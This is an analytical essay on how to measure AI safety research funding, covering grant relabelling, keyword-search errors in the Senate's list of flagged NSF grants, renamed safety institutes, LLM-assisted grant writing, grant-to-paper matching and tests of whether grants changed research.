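Nanotechnology is a well-documented case of relabelling. The word originally meant building tiny machines atom by atom. Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, complained in *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL* (2003) that scientists were using the name to dress up small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science. *A Map of the Nanoworld* describes researchers who had learnt to match their work to "the latest terms in vogue". In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, a scientist considers what would happen if the word began to doom grant applications. His first thought is that nothing would change, because researchers would relabel their work again.

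Word counts are firmer evidence than insiders' opinions. *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2012) tracked the 100 most common terms in the field's paper titles and found shifts around 1991, when NSF started its first nanoparticle programme, and 1998, when it started a broader nanotechnology initiative. But a paper published in 1991 can hardly have come from a grant programme that began that year. Researchers may have changed their titles to attract the new money, or NSF may have been responding to a field that was already changing.

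Comparing project descriptions with papers can show which terms are used mostly for fundraising. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) made this comparison for 341 NSF-funded projects on computing tools for science. "Collaborative" and "demonstration" were more prominent in the project descriptions than in the papers, probably partly because applicants were echoing NSF. "Grid", a way of linking distant computers, was central to the papers but only moderately common in the descriptions.

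No comparable study seems to exist for AI safety. The closest evidence is a remark by an industry practitioner in *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022), who said that people now prefer to call constraint programming "symbolic AI", possibly to improve their chances of funding. Constraint programming is a decades-old method of solving problems by stating the conditions an answer must meet. Quantum physicists interviewed for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) described similar pressure, and one said the funding system forces researchers into "twisting a little bit your story". These comments make relabelling in AI safety plausible but don't show how common it is.

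A new label can be accurate. A team that has spent ten years proving that learned controllers can't crash a drone was arguably doing AI safety all along. If it adopts the term after a funder offers money for safety, the later count is right and the earlier one was too low, but the increase between them comes from the change of label rather than from more safety work.

### The Senate's list of flagged grants

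Politics can make a word risky to use in a grant proposal as quickly as funding can make it attractive. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the US Senate Commerce Committee reported that 3,483 NSF grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. The following February, the committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* announced the release of the full database.

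A critical staff report by House Science Committee Democrats reprints the method, which narrowed the list in stages:

| Grants kept at each stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All NSF grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Those with at least one keyword | 29,099 |
| Those with more than one keyword | 25,981 |
| Those that a spreadsheet formula identified as DEI | 12,295 |
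| Those that still had more than one keyword | 6,580 |
| Those left after a search for words with several meanings | 3,514 |
| Those left after staff read 1,461 grants individually | 3,483 |

The keywords matched 90 percent of all NSF grants, so they were little help in telling kinds of projects apart. The result depended on the later stages, including a formula that the Senate staff did not disclose.

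When the Senate staff read 1,461 grants individually, they rejected only 31, or 2 percent. The House Democrats applied that rate to the whole list and estimated that more than 70 entries were wrong even by the Senate staff's standards. But the staff had already removed the errors they found, so the rate should apply only to the 2,053 grants they hadn't read, which gives about 44 wrong entries.

An outside reader found a much higher error rate. A blogger read 100 randomly chosen abstracts for Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* and judged that 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the share that fitted is about 31 to 50 percent. One person did all the reading in an hour, or 36 seconds per abstract, so a second reader might judge some abstracts differently, especially the borderline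 ones.

The two error rates differ so much mainly because the readers applied different definitions. About 90 percent of the blogger's false positives were ordinary science projects with a sentence about helping women or minorities. Federal law requires NSF to consider a project's wider benefits to society, including broader participation in science. A reader who counts any mention of diversity will keep these projects, while one who requires diversity to be the main subject will reject them. A search for AI safety has the same weakness if applicants end unrelated abstracts with a promise of "trustworthy" AI.

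ProPublica found other errors that an analyst of AI grants could easily repeat. The list included a study of mint plants, apparently because its description contained "diversify" and "female". It also included a biosensor project that used "POC" to mean "point of care" rather than "people of color". One flood-control project may have matched only because of a paragraph that NSF had written about the funding programme. The same paragraph appeared in more than two dozen other grants on the list. Deleting repeated text before searching prevents a funder's standard paragraph from producing dozens of matches.

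The list also affected AI research. Flagged awards that mentioned artificial intelligence were worth $217 million, according to the House Democrats. The keywords included "biases", "discrimination" and "barrier". Fairness researchers use the first two, and engineers use "barrier functions" to prove that a robot will stay within safe limits. If fairness researchers now write "systematic error" instead of "bias", a search for "bias" will show a decline even if their work hasn't changed.

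### Rewording and real changes after 2025

In early 2025, NSF staff reviewed about 10,000 existing grants using keywords that House Democrats matched to the Senate list. In March the agency advised applicants against avoiding particular words as a way to comply with the president's orders. But *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, reports that some NSF-funded scientists had been asked to adjust their wording.

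Climate research shows how much rewording can affect a keyword count. *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (Government Executive, 2026) presents an analysis by the news site Grist, which found that NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. The article gives the drop as 77 percent, but its counts give 83 percent. NSF also approved fewer climate projects in this period, so rewording explains only part of the fall.

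The strongest evidence of rewording comes from comparing two versions of the same grant. BMJ Group describes a study of 17,701 NIH grants, including 1,967 whose abstracts the researchers could compare between 2024 and 2025. Words on published lists of discouraged terms disappeared from the 2025 versions at ten times the rate of other words.

The same study's overall trend is harder to interpret. Use of the listed words fell 51 percent between October and November 2024, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000, but only 25 percent from January 2024 to June 2025. October may have been unusually high, or some of the words may have returned later. Most applicants for the November grants had probably also written their proposals before that month's presidential election, so rewording is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

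Sometimes the government asked researchers to change the project itself. The University of Minnesota's *Unsolicited Inquiries from NSF* warns researchers that the agency may ask them to change the scope of their work, for example by removing diversity activities. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that NSF wanted his team to replace a promise to consult diverse farmers with one to consult "all American farmers". That altered the project's outreach but apparently not its research on how climate affects agriculture.

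A label can also remain on a project after the politics that made it useful have changed. An Agriculture Department scientist told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had nothing to do with climate change and had carried a climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then cut its funding. A keyword count would record this as the end of a climate project.

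Some published analyses treat disappearing words as a change in priorities. Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* quotes a research director who sees the decline as evidence that the administration is addressing politicised research. According to The Daily Signal's *Gravy Train Ends*, the value of awards containing at least one of seven DEI terms fell from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $400 million in 2025. One of the terms is "underrepresented", so if a $5 million physics project deletes an outreach sentence containing its only listed term, the total falls by $5 million even though the physics is the same. NSF did cancel many diversity projects, but the 88 percent fall includes both those cancellations and projects that only changed their wording.

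Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026) reports that NIH's checks for words about race and gender have delayed payments and forced scientists to rewrite proposals. Abstracts from 2026 may therefore be as hard to compare with older ones as abstracts from 2025 are.

### Renamed safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary said the institute's work "won't change". But the government also announced a team to study criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), still included risks from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore kept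 its main subject, but expanded its work on misuse.

The American change is harder to assess. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) says the centre remains part of the agency and still arranges testing and joint research with companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports a new focus on "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests for these dangers count as dangerous-capability evaluation whatever the centre is called. To learn whether research on less immediate risks has declined, an analyst would need to compare the centre's staff and publications before and after June 2025.

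Anyone searching for papers or grants linked to these institutes needs both the old and new names. Adding "security" to a general list of safety terms is riskier, because it brings in ordinary cybersecurity research. Terms for AI itself can also change. NSF's adoption of "super intelligence" in September 2026 could shrink a set of AI awards collected by searching for "artificial intelligence", which would distort every share calculated from it.

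### Abstracts written with language models

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied how the use of these models relates to the content of grant proposals. They obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large US universities, including rejected ones, and collected the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. All the projects had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

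To detect machine-written text, they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. This gave them typical word frequencies for human and machine versions of the same material. They could then estimate what fraction of the sentences in newer abstracts a language model had written or changed. For a single word, the principle is:

observed frequency = machine fraction × machine frequency + (1 − machine fraction) × human frequency

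If a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of machine sentences and 2 percent of new sentences, the machine-written share of the new sentences is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10 percent. The actual method combines evidence from many words. By this measure, use of language models rose sharply from 2023. The newer abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no machine-written sentences and one with around 10 to 15 percent.

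Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each project was. They used software to convert each abstract into a series of numbers representing its content, and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year. They ranked the projects by this distance within each year. To avoid comparing different kinds of scientists, they checked whether the same investigator's projects became less distinctive when the abstracts showed more machine writing.

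Awards with high use of language models (the 75th percentile) were less distinctive than those with low use (the 25th percentile), by about 5 percentile points at NSF and about 4 at NIH. At NSF, that difference would move a typical award from the 50th percentile of distinctiveness to about the 45th, a little closer to what the agency had just funded.

Qian and colleagues tested whether the drop occurred only because language models make different ideas sound alike. They measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after a language model rewrote them. The wording changed substantially, but average distinctiveness stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the later projects became more alike in their ideas and not only in their style.

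The test is inconclusive. The abstracts of grants funded before 2021 were written by people, so the test may miss a resemblance between newer abstracts that all contain machine-written text. Researchers may also use language models more for routine proposals, in which case the models would not have caused the convergence. For this reason, Qian and colleagues present their results as correlations.

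Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, used a simpler method on 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026. He counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 51.9 percent at NSF, 27.3 percent at NIH and 53.6 percent at UKRI. The absolute change is small. A 300-word NSF abstract contained about 0.8 of these expressions on average before ChatGPT and 1.3 afterwards. The length of abstracts and sentences hardly changed.

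At NSF, computing was among the areas with the largest increases, so the wording of AI abstracts has probably changed more than that of NSF abstracts overall. This matters if a list of safety terms includes general words of praise such as "robust" or "reliable". An analyst can check for this effect by counting the same words in chemistry awards. If "robust" became 30 percent more common there and 35 percent more common in AI awards, most of the increase in AI probably reflects writing style.

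The expressions Naser counted have recently become less common at NSF and UKRI but not at NIH. Newer models may overuse different words, or researchers may have learnt to remove the old ones. Naser warns that the count is not "a stable instrument", so a fall doesn't show that researchers have stopped using language models.

### Testing for a change of wording

The quickest test is to search every year with both the old and the new terms. Suppose the old list contains "reliability" and "verification", and the new one contains "AI safety" and "AI alignment". A funder's awards might look like this:

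| Awards that contain | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only old terms | 40 | 12 |
| Both old and new terms | 8 | 20 |
| Only new terms | 2 | 20 |
| Any old term | 48 | 32 |
| Any new term | 10 | 40 |
| Any term from either list | 50 | 52 |

The number of projects matching the old terms falls by a third and the number matching the new terms grows fourfold, but the combined total rises by only 4 percent. This suggests relabelling but doesn't prove it, because 20 old projects could have ended while 20 different ones began. The analyst also has to check the precision of both lists of terms, since a vague new term can inflate the combined total.

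Following the same investigators helps to separate these possibilities. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer did this for economists in *Science under Threat* (2026), after the US government's list of discouraged words became public in early 2025. They collected 14,412 working papers and compared authors at American universities that depend heavily on NSF with authors at those that depend on it less. They used a language model to check the context of each listed word, because "equity" in economics often means company shares.

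Abstracts from the more dependent universities became 7.5 percentage points less likely, relative to those from the other universities, to use a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment. When Rohner and colleagues compared each author only with their own earlier papers, the fall was 4.6 points, just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, so some of the 7.5-point fall may come from changes in who was writing. The fall persisted in papers that didn't acknowledge NSF money, which suggests that authors were also thinking about future grants or their careers.

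Rohner and colleagues also searched the full papers, where a topic is harder to hide than in an abstract. The results were in the same direction but less precise, so it remains unclear how many economists changed their subject and how many changed only their wording. For AI safety, an analyst can compare the methods in investigators' papers before and after they adopt a new term. This comparison misses people who are new to the field, so the analyst has to count their awards separately.

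Reading abstracts without dates also covers newcomers. The analyst draws a random sample of the same size from each year, removes dates and award numbers, and masks loaded terms such as "AI safety", "trustworthy" and "bias", as well as product names such as ChatGPT, which reveal the period. Two readers then classify each project by what the team plans to do. Suppose readers who see the original text count 20 safety projects among 200 from 2022 and 36 among 200 from 2025, while readers of the masked text count 28 and 30. In that case, most of the apparent 80 percent growth comes from the labels, though samples this small can't rule out a modest real increase.

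Programme codes identify the programme that paid for an award, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on the applicant's wording. If a reliability programme makes as many awards as before while "reliability" disappears from the award abstracts, the vocabulary has probably changed more than the work. But a code can cover many subjects, and agencies merge and close programmes. For example, the count of new awards under the code for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would drop to zero once that programme ended, even if the same teams continued their safety research with money from other programmes.

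## Linking grants to papers and testing whether money changed the research

To see what research a grant supported, an analyst has to match the grant to papers. A match shows that the authors credited the grant, but they might have done the same work with other money. Research that would not have happened without the funding is called additional, and testing for additionality requires data that few funders publish.

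### Matching grants to papers

The most exact way to link a grant to a paper is through the award number in the paper's funding acknowledgement. For example, *Who Leads Whom*, by Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, credits NSF grant "NSF-0835614". The analyst strips the prefix and looks up 0835614 in NSF's award database. Spreadsheets often delete a leading zero, which breaks the match for NSF awards from the 2000s. Checking that one of the award's investigators is an author of the paper also helps, because one mistyped digit can lead to somebody else's grant.

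Many acknowledgements name a funder but give no grant number. For these papers, the analyst can use a database with a funder field. Publishers deposit funders' names in Crossref, a registry of published research, and OpenAlex adds names it extracts from the full text of papers.

Grant holders also report their own publications, and some funders add them to the award record. These lists can include papers with no funding acknowledgement, but they are often incomplete, as NSF's sparse links for materials science showed. Papers published after a grant holder's last report are easily missed.

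Comparing two of these sources gives an estimate of how many papers both missed. Suppose a search of acknowledgements finds 80 papers from a programme and grant holders report 60, with 48 papers on both lists. The acknowledgements therefore cover 48 of the 60 reported papers, or 80 percent. If they cover the same share of all the programme's papers, the total is 80/0.8 = 100. The two lists together contain 92 papers, so both missed an estimated 8. This estimate is too low if researchers who forget to acknowledge a grant also forget to report their papers.

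### How much funder data is missing

*Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026) tested several databases on 5,004 papers funded by Dutch Research Council grants, so every paper should have had a funder on record. *Open funding metadata* (Kramer, 2026) ran the same test on OpenAIRE, an open database that began with European funders.

| Database | Papers with any funder recorded |
|---|---|
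| Web of Science | 83.1% |
| Dimensions | 81.1% |
| Scopus | 78.1% |
| OpenAlex | 78.0% |
| Crossref | 67% |
| OpenAIRE | 61.0% |

Even the best database had no funder for about one paper in six. The percentages also include papers listed with the wrong funder. Crossref named the Dutch council for only 53 percent of the papers and had its correct identifier for 45 percent, so a search by identifier would have missed more than half of the council's papers.

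Improvements in a database can look like growth in funding. OpenAlex used to take its funder data only from Crossref, which covered 67 percent of these papers. OpenAlex now covers 78 percent, so its count of funded papers would have risen by at least 16 percent even with no new grants. The improvement is uneven. By February 2026 OpenAlex had extracted text from 78 percent of the papers free on publishers' websites, but from only 7 percent of those free only in repositories. If its text extraction rate for AI preprints is similarly low, it will miss many of their funders.

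Coverage also varies by field. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgments* compared databases with hand-coded acknowledgements from 7,510 British cancer papers. Web of Science had about 93 percent of the papers that acknowledged a funder, while the medical database MEDLINE had less than half. Databases can also record different grants from the same sentence. In one acknowledgement described in Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties*, Web of Science and Scopus recorded only a US Department of Energy grant number, while Dimensions and Crossref recorded only one from the American Heart Association.

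For AI, the closest figures come from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which used Scopus to study 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. At the two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, 36 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022 had a public or non-profit funder, about 10 percent had funding from a large technology company, and 53 percent had no recorded funder. The version of Scopus used in the study did not include NeurIPS.

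Those 53 percent include some funded research. Company employees rarely list their salaries as funding, and some authors leave out their grants. Reading the full papers helps only partly. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, used a language model to extract funders from the full text of over 100,000 papers that cite large AI models. The model did well on a hand-labelled sample of 96 papers, scoring between 0.84 and 0.93 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But 44 percent of the papers contained no funding statement.

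The labels "public" and "private" also need checking, because studies define them differently. Trišović and Sivaloganathan put Open Philanthropy in the same "private" category as Google and Nvidia, whereas Gnewuch and Ruas group non-profit funders with governments. An analyst who took "public" money from the second study and "private" money from the first would count philanthropy twice.

### Who is behind the conference papers

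The conference tracker has the only large set of funder links specific to AI safety papers. Its makers obtained the full text of about 2,300 of its safety papers and searched the first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers, or 26 percent, had a confirmed link.

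Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10) and the Future of Life Institute (8). The gap partly reflects who hands out the money, since Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of the 120 papers may also come from the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund, where NSF chose the projects.

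The tracker lists MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, as the lead organisation on 48 papers and the Canadian institute Mila on 46, slightly more than Google DeepMind. The tracker's rules favour non-company groups, because a company counts as the lead only if its own staff led the paper. OpenAI authors appear on 74 papers and Anthropic authors on 51.

The share of papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder fell from 56 percent in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16 percent in 2026 (150 of 954). Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, since the Wilson interval runs from 27 to 81 percent. A better comparison is with 2019 to 2025 as a whole, when about 450 of 1,350 papers had a link, or a third (the totals minus the 2026 figures). The share therefore seems to have halved, even though the number of linked papers grew thirtyfold from 2019 to 2026. The makers estimate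 that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations, which is too few to explain the fall unless most of the misses were recent.

The tracker's makers conclude that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the established safety community. That is probably right, but the growth may still have been funded, since a professor with an NSF grant and no tie to a listed organisation would normally count as an outsider. The funder results that the makers highlight cover only philanthropies, not NSF, UKRI or any other government agency, so readers can't tell from them whether Open Philanthropy supports more safety papers than governments do. If the 36 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas found also applied to the 954 papers from 2026, about 340 of them would credit a public or non-profit funder, more than twice the number with any link in the tracker.

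The list of funder names also needs updating. If it omits Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, the funder's support will seem to fall sharply over the next few years.

### Why money and papers can rise together

Funding may draw researchers into a subject, funders may follow a field that is already growing, or researchers and funders may both react to the same event. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI's failures visible to researchers, officials and donors at once, so safety grants and safety papers could have increased together without either causing the other.

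Comparing the number of grants with the number of papers can rule out some explanations. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had just made its first awards, to 11 projects. For those projects to account for the increase, each would have had to produce about 24 conference papers in little more than a year. The programme may have helped, but something else caused most of the increase.

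Philanthropy is harder to rule out. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research other than benchmarks appears to have fallen by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the number of papers rose quickly. But many of the 2024 papers could have come from 2022 grants, so the comparison is little evidence that the money didn't matter unless the analyst allows for that delay.

### Allowing for the delay

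Suppose each award produces five papers, with 10 percent published in the year of the award, 30 percent in each of the next two years, 20 percent in the third year after the award and 10 percent in the fourth. A funder that has long made 20 awards a year raises the number to 40 in 2024.

| Year | New awards | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 100 |
| 2024 | 40 | 110 |
| 2025 | 40 | 140 |
| 2026 | 40 | 170 |
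| 2027 | 40 | 190 |
| 2028 | 40 | 200 |

Papers also double, but not until 2028. An analyst who divided each year's papers by that year's awards would see papers per award fall from 5 to 2.75 in 2024, even though each award still produces as many papers as before.

A fairer method is to group awards by starting year and count each group's papers over the same number of years. In their study of language models in grant writing, Qian and colleagues counted the first one to two years of papers from awards that began in 2023 and 2024. Among older awards, early output appeared to be a meaningful share of the eventual total and to help predict it. However, output per award can change for other reasons. NIH awards with heavy use of language models in their abstracts led to about 5 percent more papers than those with light use, while NSF awards showed no clear difference.

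When individual links are missing, an analyst can compare whole topics. Shi and colleagues used software to sort about 471,000 computer science papers and 17,000 NSF grant abstracts, mostly from 1991 to 2008, into 150 topics. For each topic they calculated its share of papers and of grants in every year, and put both series on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then moved the paper series backwards and forwards in time to find the best match:

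match at a delay of d years = sum over all years of [grants in year y × papers in year y + d]

The estimated delay is the one with the highest total. Papers came after grants in 67 topics and before them in 49, and the two moved together in 34. Grants were three years ahead in neural networks, while papers were two years ahead in security and cryptography, which fits a funder following the field. No single delay would suit all of computing, so an analyst shouldn't assume one for all of AI safety.

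The method works best for topics that rise and fall, because the peaks can be lined up. Two series that only rise will match fairly well at almost any delay, and the number of AI safety papers has risen every year since 2019. Even when grants clearly rise before papers, this doesn't prove that the funding caused the research, since an outside event can affect grants sooner than papers.

The date of a funder's first grant on a topic is even weaker evidence. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) compared eight funders with software designed to spot new topics early. For 56 of 63 successful topics, NIH had made a grant naming the topic before the software listed it. But NIH makes so many grants that it will name most medical topics early whether or not it leads the field. The results were also sensitive to how dates and names were handled. One correction cut the median lead from 87.6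 to 57.6 months, and most of the topics that funders seemed never to have named turned up under older names.

### Comparing winners with near misses

The best evidence on additionality comes from comparing researchers who won a grant with similar ones who didn't. Applicants just above and just below the funding line are much more alike than winners and losers overall, because reviewers try to pick the stronger applicants. If a panel funds everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants who score 70 and 69 may differ by little more than luck, so a gap in their later work is good evidence of what the grant did.

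A grant's effect on output can be small. One analysis covered every application for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000, funded or not, and used a statistical method to separate the grant's effect from the applicants' ability. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without it. If a winner credited the grant in all 15 papers, a count of acknowledgements would overstate its effect fifteenfold.

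The likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The comparison therefore measures how much one grant adds over the applicant's next best option, which can be small even if research funding as a whole matters a great deal. In AI safety, a team that NSF rejects might seek funding from Coefficient Giving or take jobs at a company.

These comparisons need many applicants. Suppose researchers' five-year totals have a standard deviation of 6 papers. An analyst would then need about 565 people on each side of the line to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of one paper. The design is also harder to use at NSF, because programme officers weigh more than reviewers' ratings, so there may be no sharp line.

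Funders could avoid the problem by using a lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants NIH and NSF to set up units that run randomised experiments on the agencies' funding methods. It points out that such units would need access to applications and review scores, which outsiders rarely get.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

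For a funder that wants more AI safety research, the number of papers matters less than whether people move into the subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied this at NIH, which sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic and invites proposals on it, using data on the applicants and what they had published before and afterwards.

Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing earlier papers with the text of the call. As Myers explains in the online appendix, two documents count as similar if they share many topics, and rare topics count for more than common ones:

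similarity = sum over all topics of (topic's weight in document A × its weight in document B)

He then modelled the decision to apply, assuming that a scientist enters a competition if the expected gain outweighs the effort. Both depend on how close the topic is to the scientist's own work, and the gain also depends on the money on offer and the likely number of rivals. He can express scientific distance in dollars by finding how much extra money attracts as many additional applicants as a closer topic does.

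The distance between a scientist's work and a call's topic had far more effect than money on whether the scientist applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to the topic raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that getting a scientist to shift topic by one standard deviation, a small move, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, the appendix's examples of next projects within one standard deviation of the average include another vaccine trial in monkeys and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

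*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that scientists would expect about $4 million in return for changing 30 percent of their research, which is more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

Myers also tested how the grants affected what researchers published. NIH's reviewers judge proposals by scientific field, but the proposals compete for money within institutes devoted to particular diseases. One of two equally good proposals can therefore be rejected because its institute has less to spend that year. Winners published more than losers whose proposals were equally good, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years, so a funder that counted papers soon after the grants would overestimate the lasting change.

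The NIH dollar figures may not apply to AI safety. Biomedical laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000 per item, while a machine-learning researcher may be able to switch topics using much the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their funding, which suggests that the topics were already unpopular. AI safety has attracted many researchers since 2022, so moving people into it may cost less. If the NIH figures were even roughly right for AI safety, though, most grants would be too small to attract researchers from distant fields. The first awards under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which averaged about $1 million per project, would then have gone mainly to people already close to the subject.

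### Tests that AI safety funders could run

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI safety grants led to research that wouldn't have happened without them. The tracker's links and the growth in papers are consistent with funding having had a large effect or almost none.

Outsiders could start without access to rejected applications. For each winner of a safety grant, they could find a researcher with a similar publication record and no such grant, then follow both. Suppose the winners go from two safety papers a year to five, while the others go from two to four. The estimated effect of the grant is one paper a year rather than three, because ChatGPT's release and the field's general growth presumably affected both groups. This estimate could still be wrong, because winners may have applied because they were already planning to move into safety.

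The UK's Alignment Project could support a better test. At the fund's average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for around 12 extra projects. The institute could compare those 12 with the best proposals it still had to turn down. A comparison this small can't detect a modest change in the number of papers, but the institute could ask the rejected teams two years later whether they did the research anyway.

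## Inferring priorities from amounts

The amount a funder gives to AI safety depends not only on how much it wants the research but also on how many researchers apply, what their projects cost and the funder's total budget. So even after an analyst has settled on a definition, removed the double counting and found that a funder gave $5 million last year, that sum doesn't show how much the funder wanted the research.

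### Proposals, success rates and award sizes

Any yearly total of new awards is the product of three numbers:

amount = proposals × success rate × average award

One funder receives 40 safety proposals and accepts 25 percent of them. Another receives 80 and accepts 12.5 percent. If every award is worth $500,000, both funders give $5 million. But the second turns away 70 teams, compared with 30 for the first, so it could probably expand its programme much further before it ran out of good proposals.

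NSF's latest budget request includes estimates of all three numbers for its research grants. The average award below is the yearly amount multiplied by the length of the grant.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 32,200 | 31,100 | −3% |
| Success rate | 18.0% | 6.8% | −63% |
| Average award | $577,000 | $700,000 | +21% |
| Total | $3.35 billion | $1.47 billion | −56% |

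Under the budget request, NSF would receive almost as many proposals and make larger awards, so the entire fall in funding would come from a lower success rate. If safety proposals succeeded at the average rate, 100 of them would produce 18 awards in 2025 and 7 in 2027, even if NSF's opinion of safety research stayed the same.

Two British programmes for AI safety have published enough to calculate success rates. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project and announced 60 grants, a success rate below 7.5 percent. The institute also reports more than 300 applications and 20 grants for its programme on protecting infrastructure and social systems, a rate below 7 percent. Neither rate is comparable with NSF's 18 percent, because NSF counts only full proposals. The Alignment Project invited full proposals from 101 applicants and funded 59 percent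 of them, but that rate isn't comparable with NSF's either, because the institute had already removed the weaker applications. The 800 applications show wide interest in alignment research, but outsiders can't tell how many deserved funding without the reviewers' scores.

Success rates also change when a funder changes how it pays for grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has begun paying for more multi-year grants in full up front, which leaves less money for other new grants that year. The success rate for established investigators fell from 27 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. NIH's leaders said the payment change was a likely reason fewer early-career researchers won grants. The number of applicants also rose.

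Counts of awards can mislead for the same reason. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, reports that NIH committed its whole budget for outside research in both fiscal 2025 and 2026. Yet the number of grants fell 12 percent, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. The number that had won a competition that year fell only 2 percent. Yearly renewals of existing projects fell more, and a grant that NIH has paid in full doesn't need them.

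NSF spent its full $8.2 billion in fiscal 2025, but the budgets of newly awarded projects came to only about $6 billion, more than a quarter less than the year before, according to Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026). New awards are a better guide to a funder's current choices than total spending, which can mislead because it includes money that follows from earlier decisions.

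### When the share and the amount move apart

Suppose a funder spends $800 million on AI and gives 2 percent of it, $16 million, to safety. Its AI budget then halves to $400 million, and safety's share rises to 3 percent, or $12 million. Safety researchers have lost a quarter of their funding, although the funder has cut other AI research by a larger proportion. If safety's share had stayed at 2 percent, they would have lost $8 million instead of $4 million.

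In NSF's 2027 request, AI likewise has a larger share of a smaller budget, but its funding drops by 32 percent, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. The request is still 3 percent higher than the $636 million at which NSF put its AI funding in fiscal 2024. AI funding seems to have jumped by half between 2024 and 2025, and part of the jump could come from a change in what NSF counts as AI. A writer could choose 2025 as the base year to show that the administration is cutting AI research, or 2024 to show steady support, so a fair account gives both comparisons.

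Interpreting a subfield's awards also requires comparing them with the funder's total. By 19 August 2026, NSF's computing directorate had made 474 new grants that fiscal year, compared with an average of 838 by the same date in 2021 to 2024, according to Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026). If the directorate's safety awards had fallen from 40 to 28 over the same period, a drop of 30 percent, their share of its awards would still have risen from 4.8 to 5.9 percent, because the total fell by 43 percent.

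### What the money buys in different subfields

Some safety research costs little beyond salaries, while other work also needs a lot of computing. Suppose two theorists each earn $100,000 a year on a three-year project, which costs $600,000. Two experimenters with the same salaries also need $600,000 of computing, so their project costs $1.2 million. A funder that spends $12 million on each kind of work pays for 20 theory projects and 10 experimental ones. The two are equal priorities when measured by money, but the funder supports twice as many theorists as experimenters.

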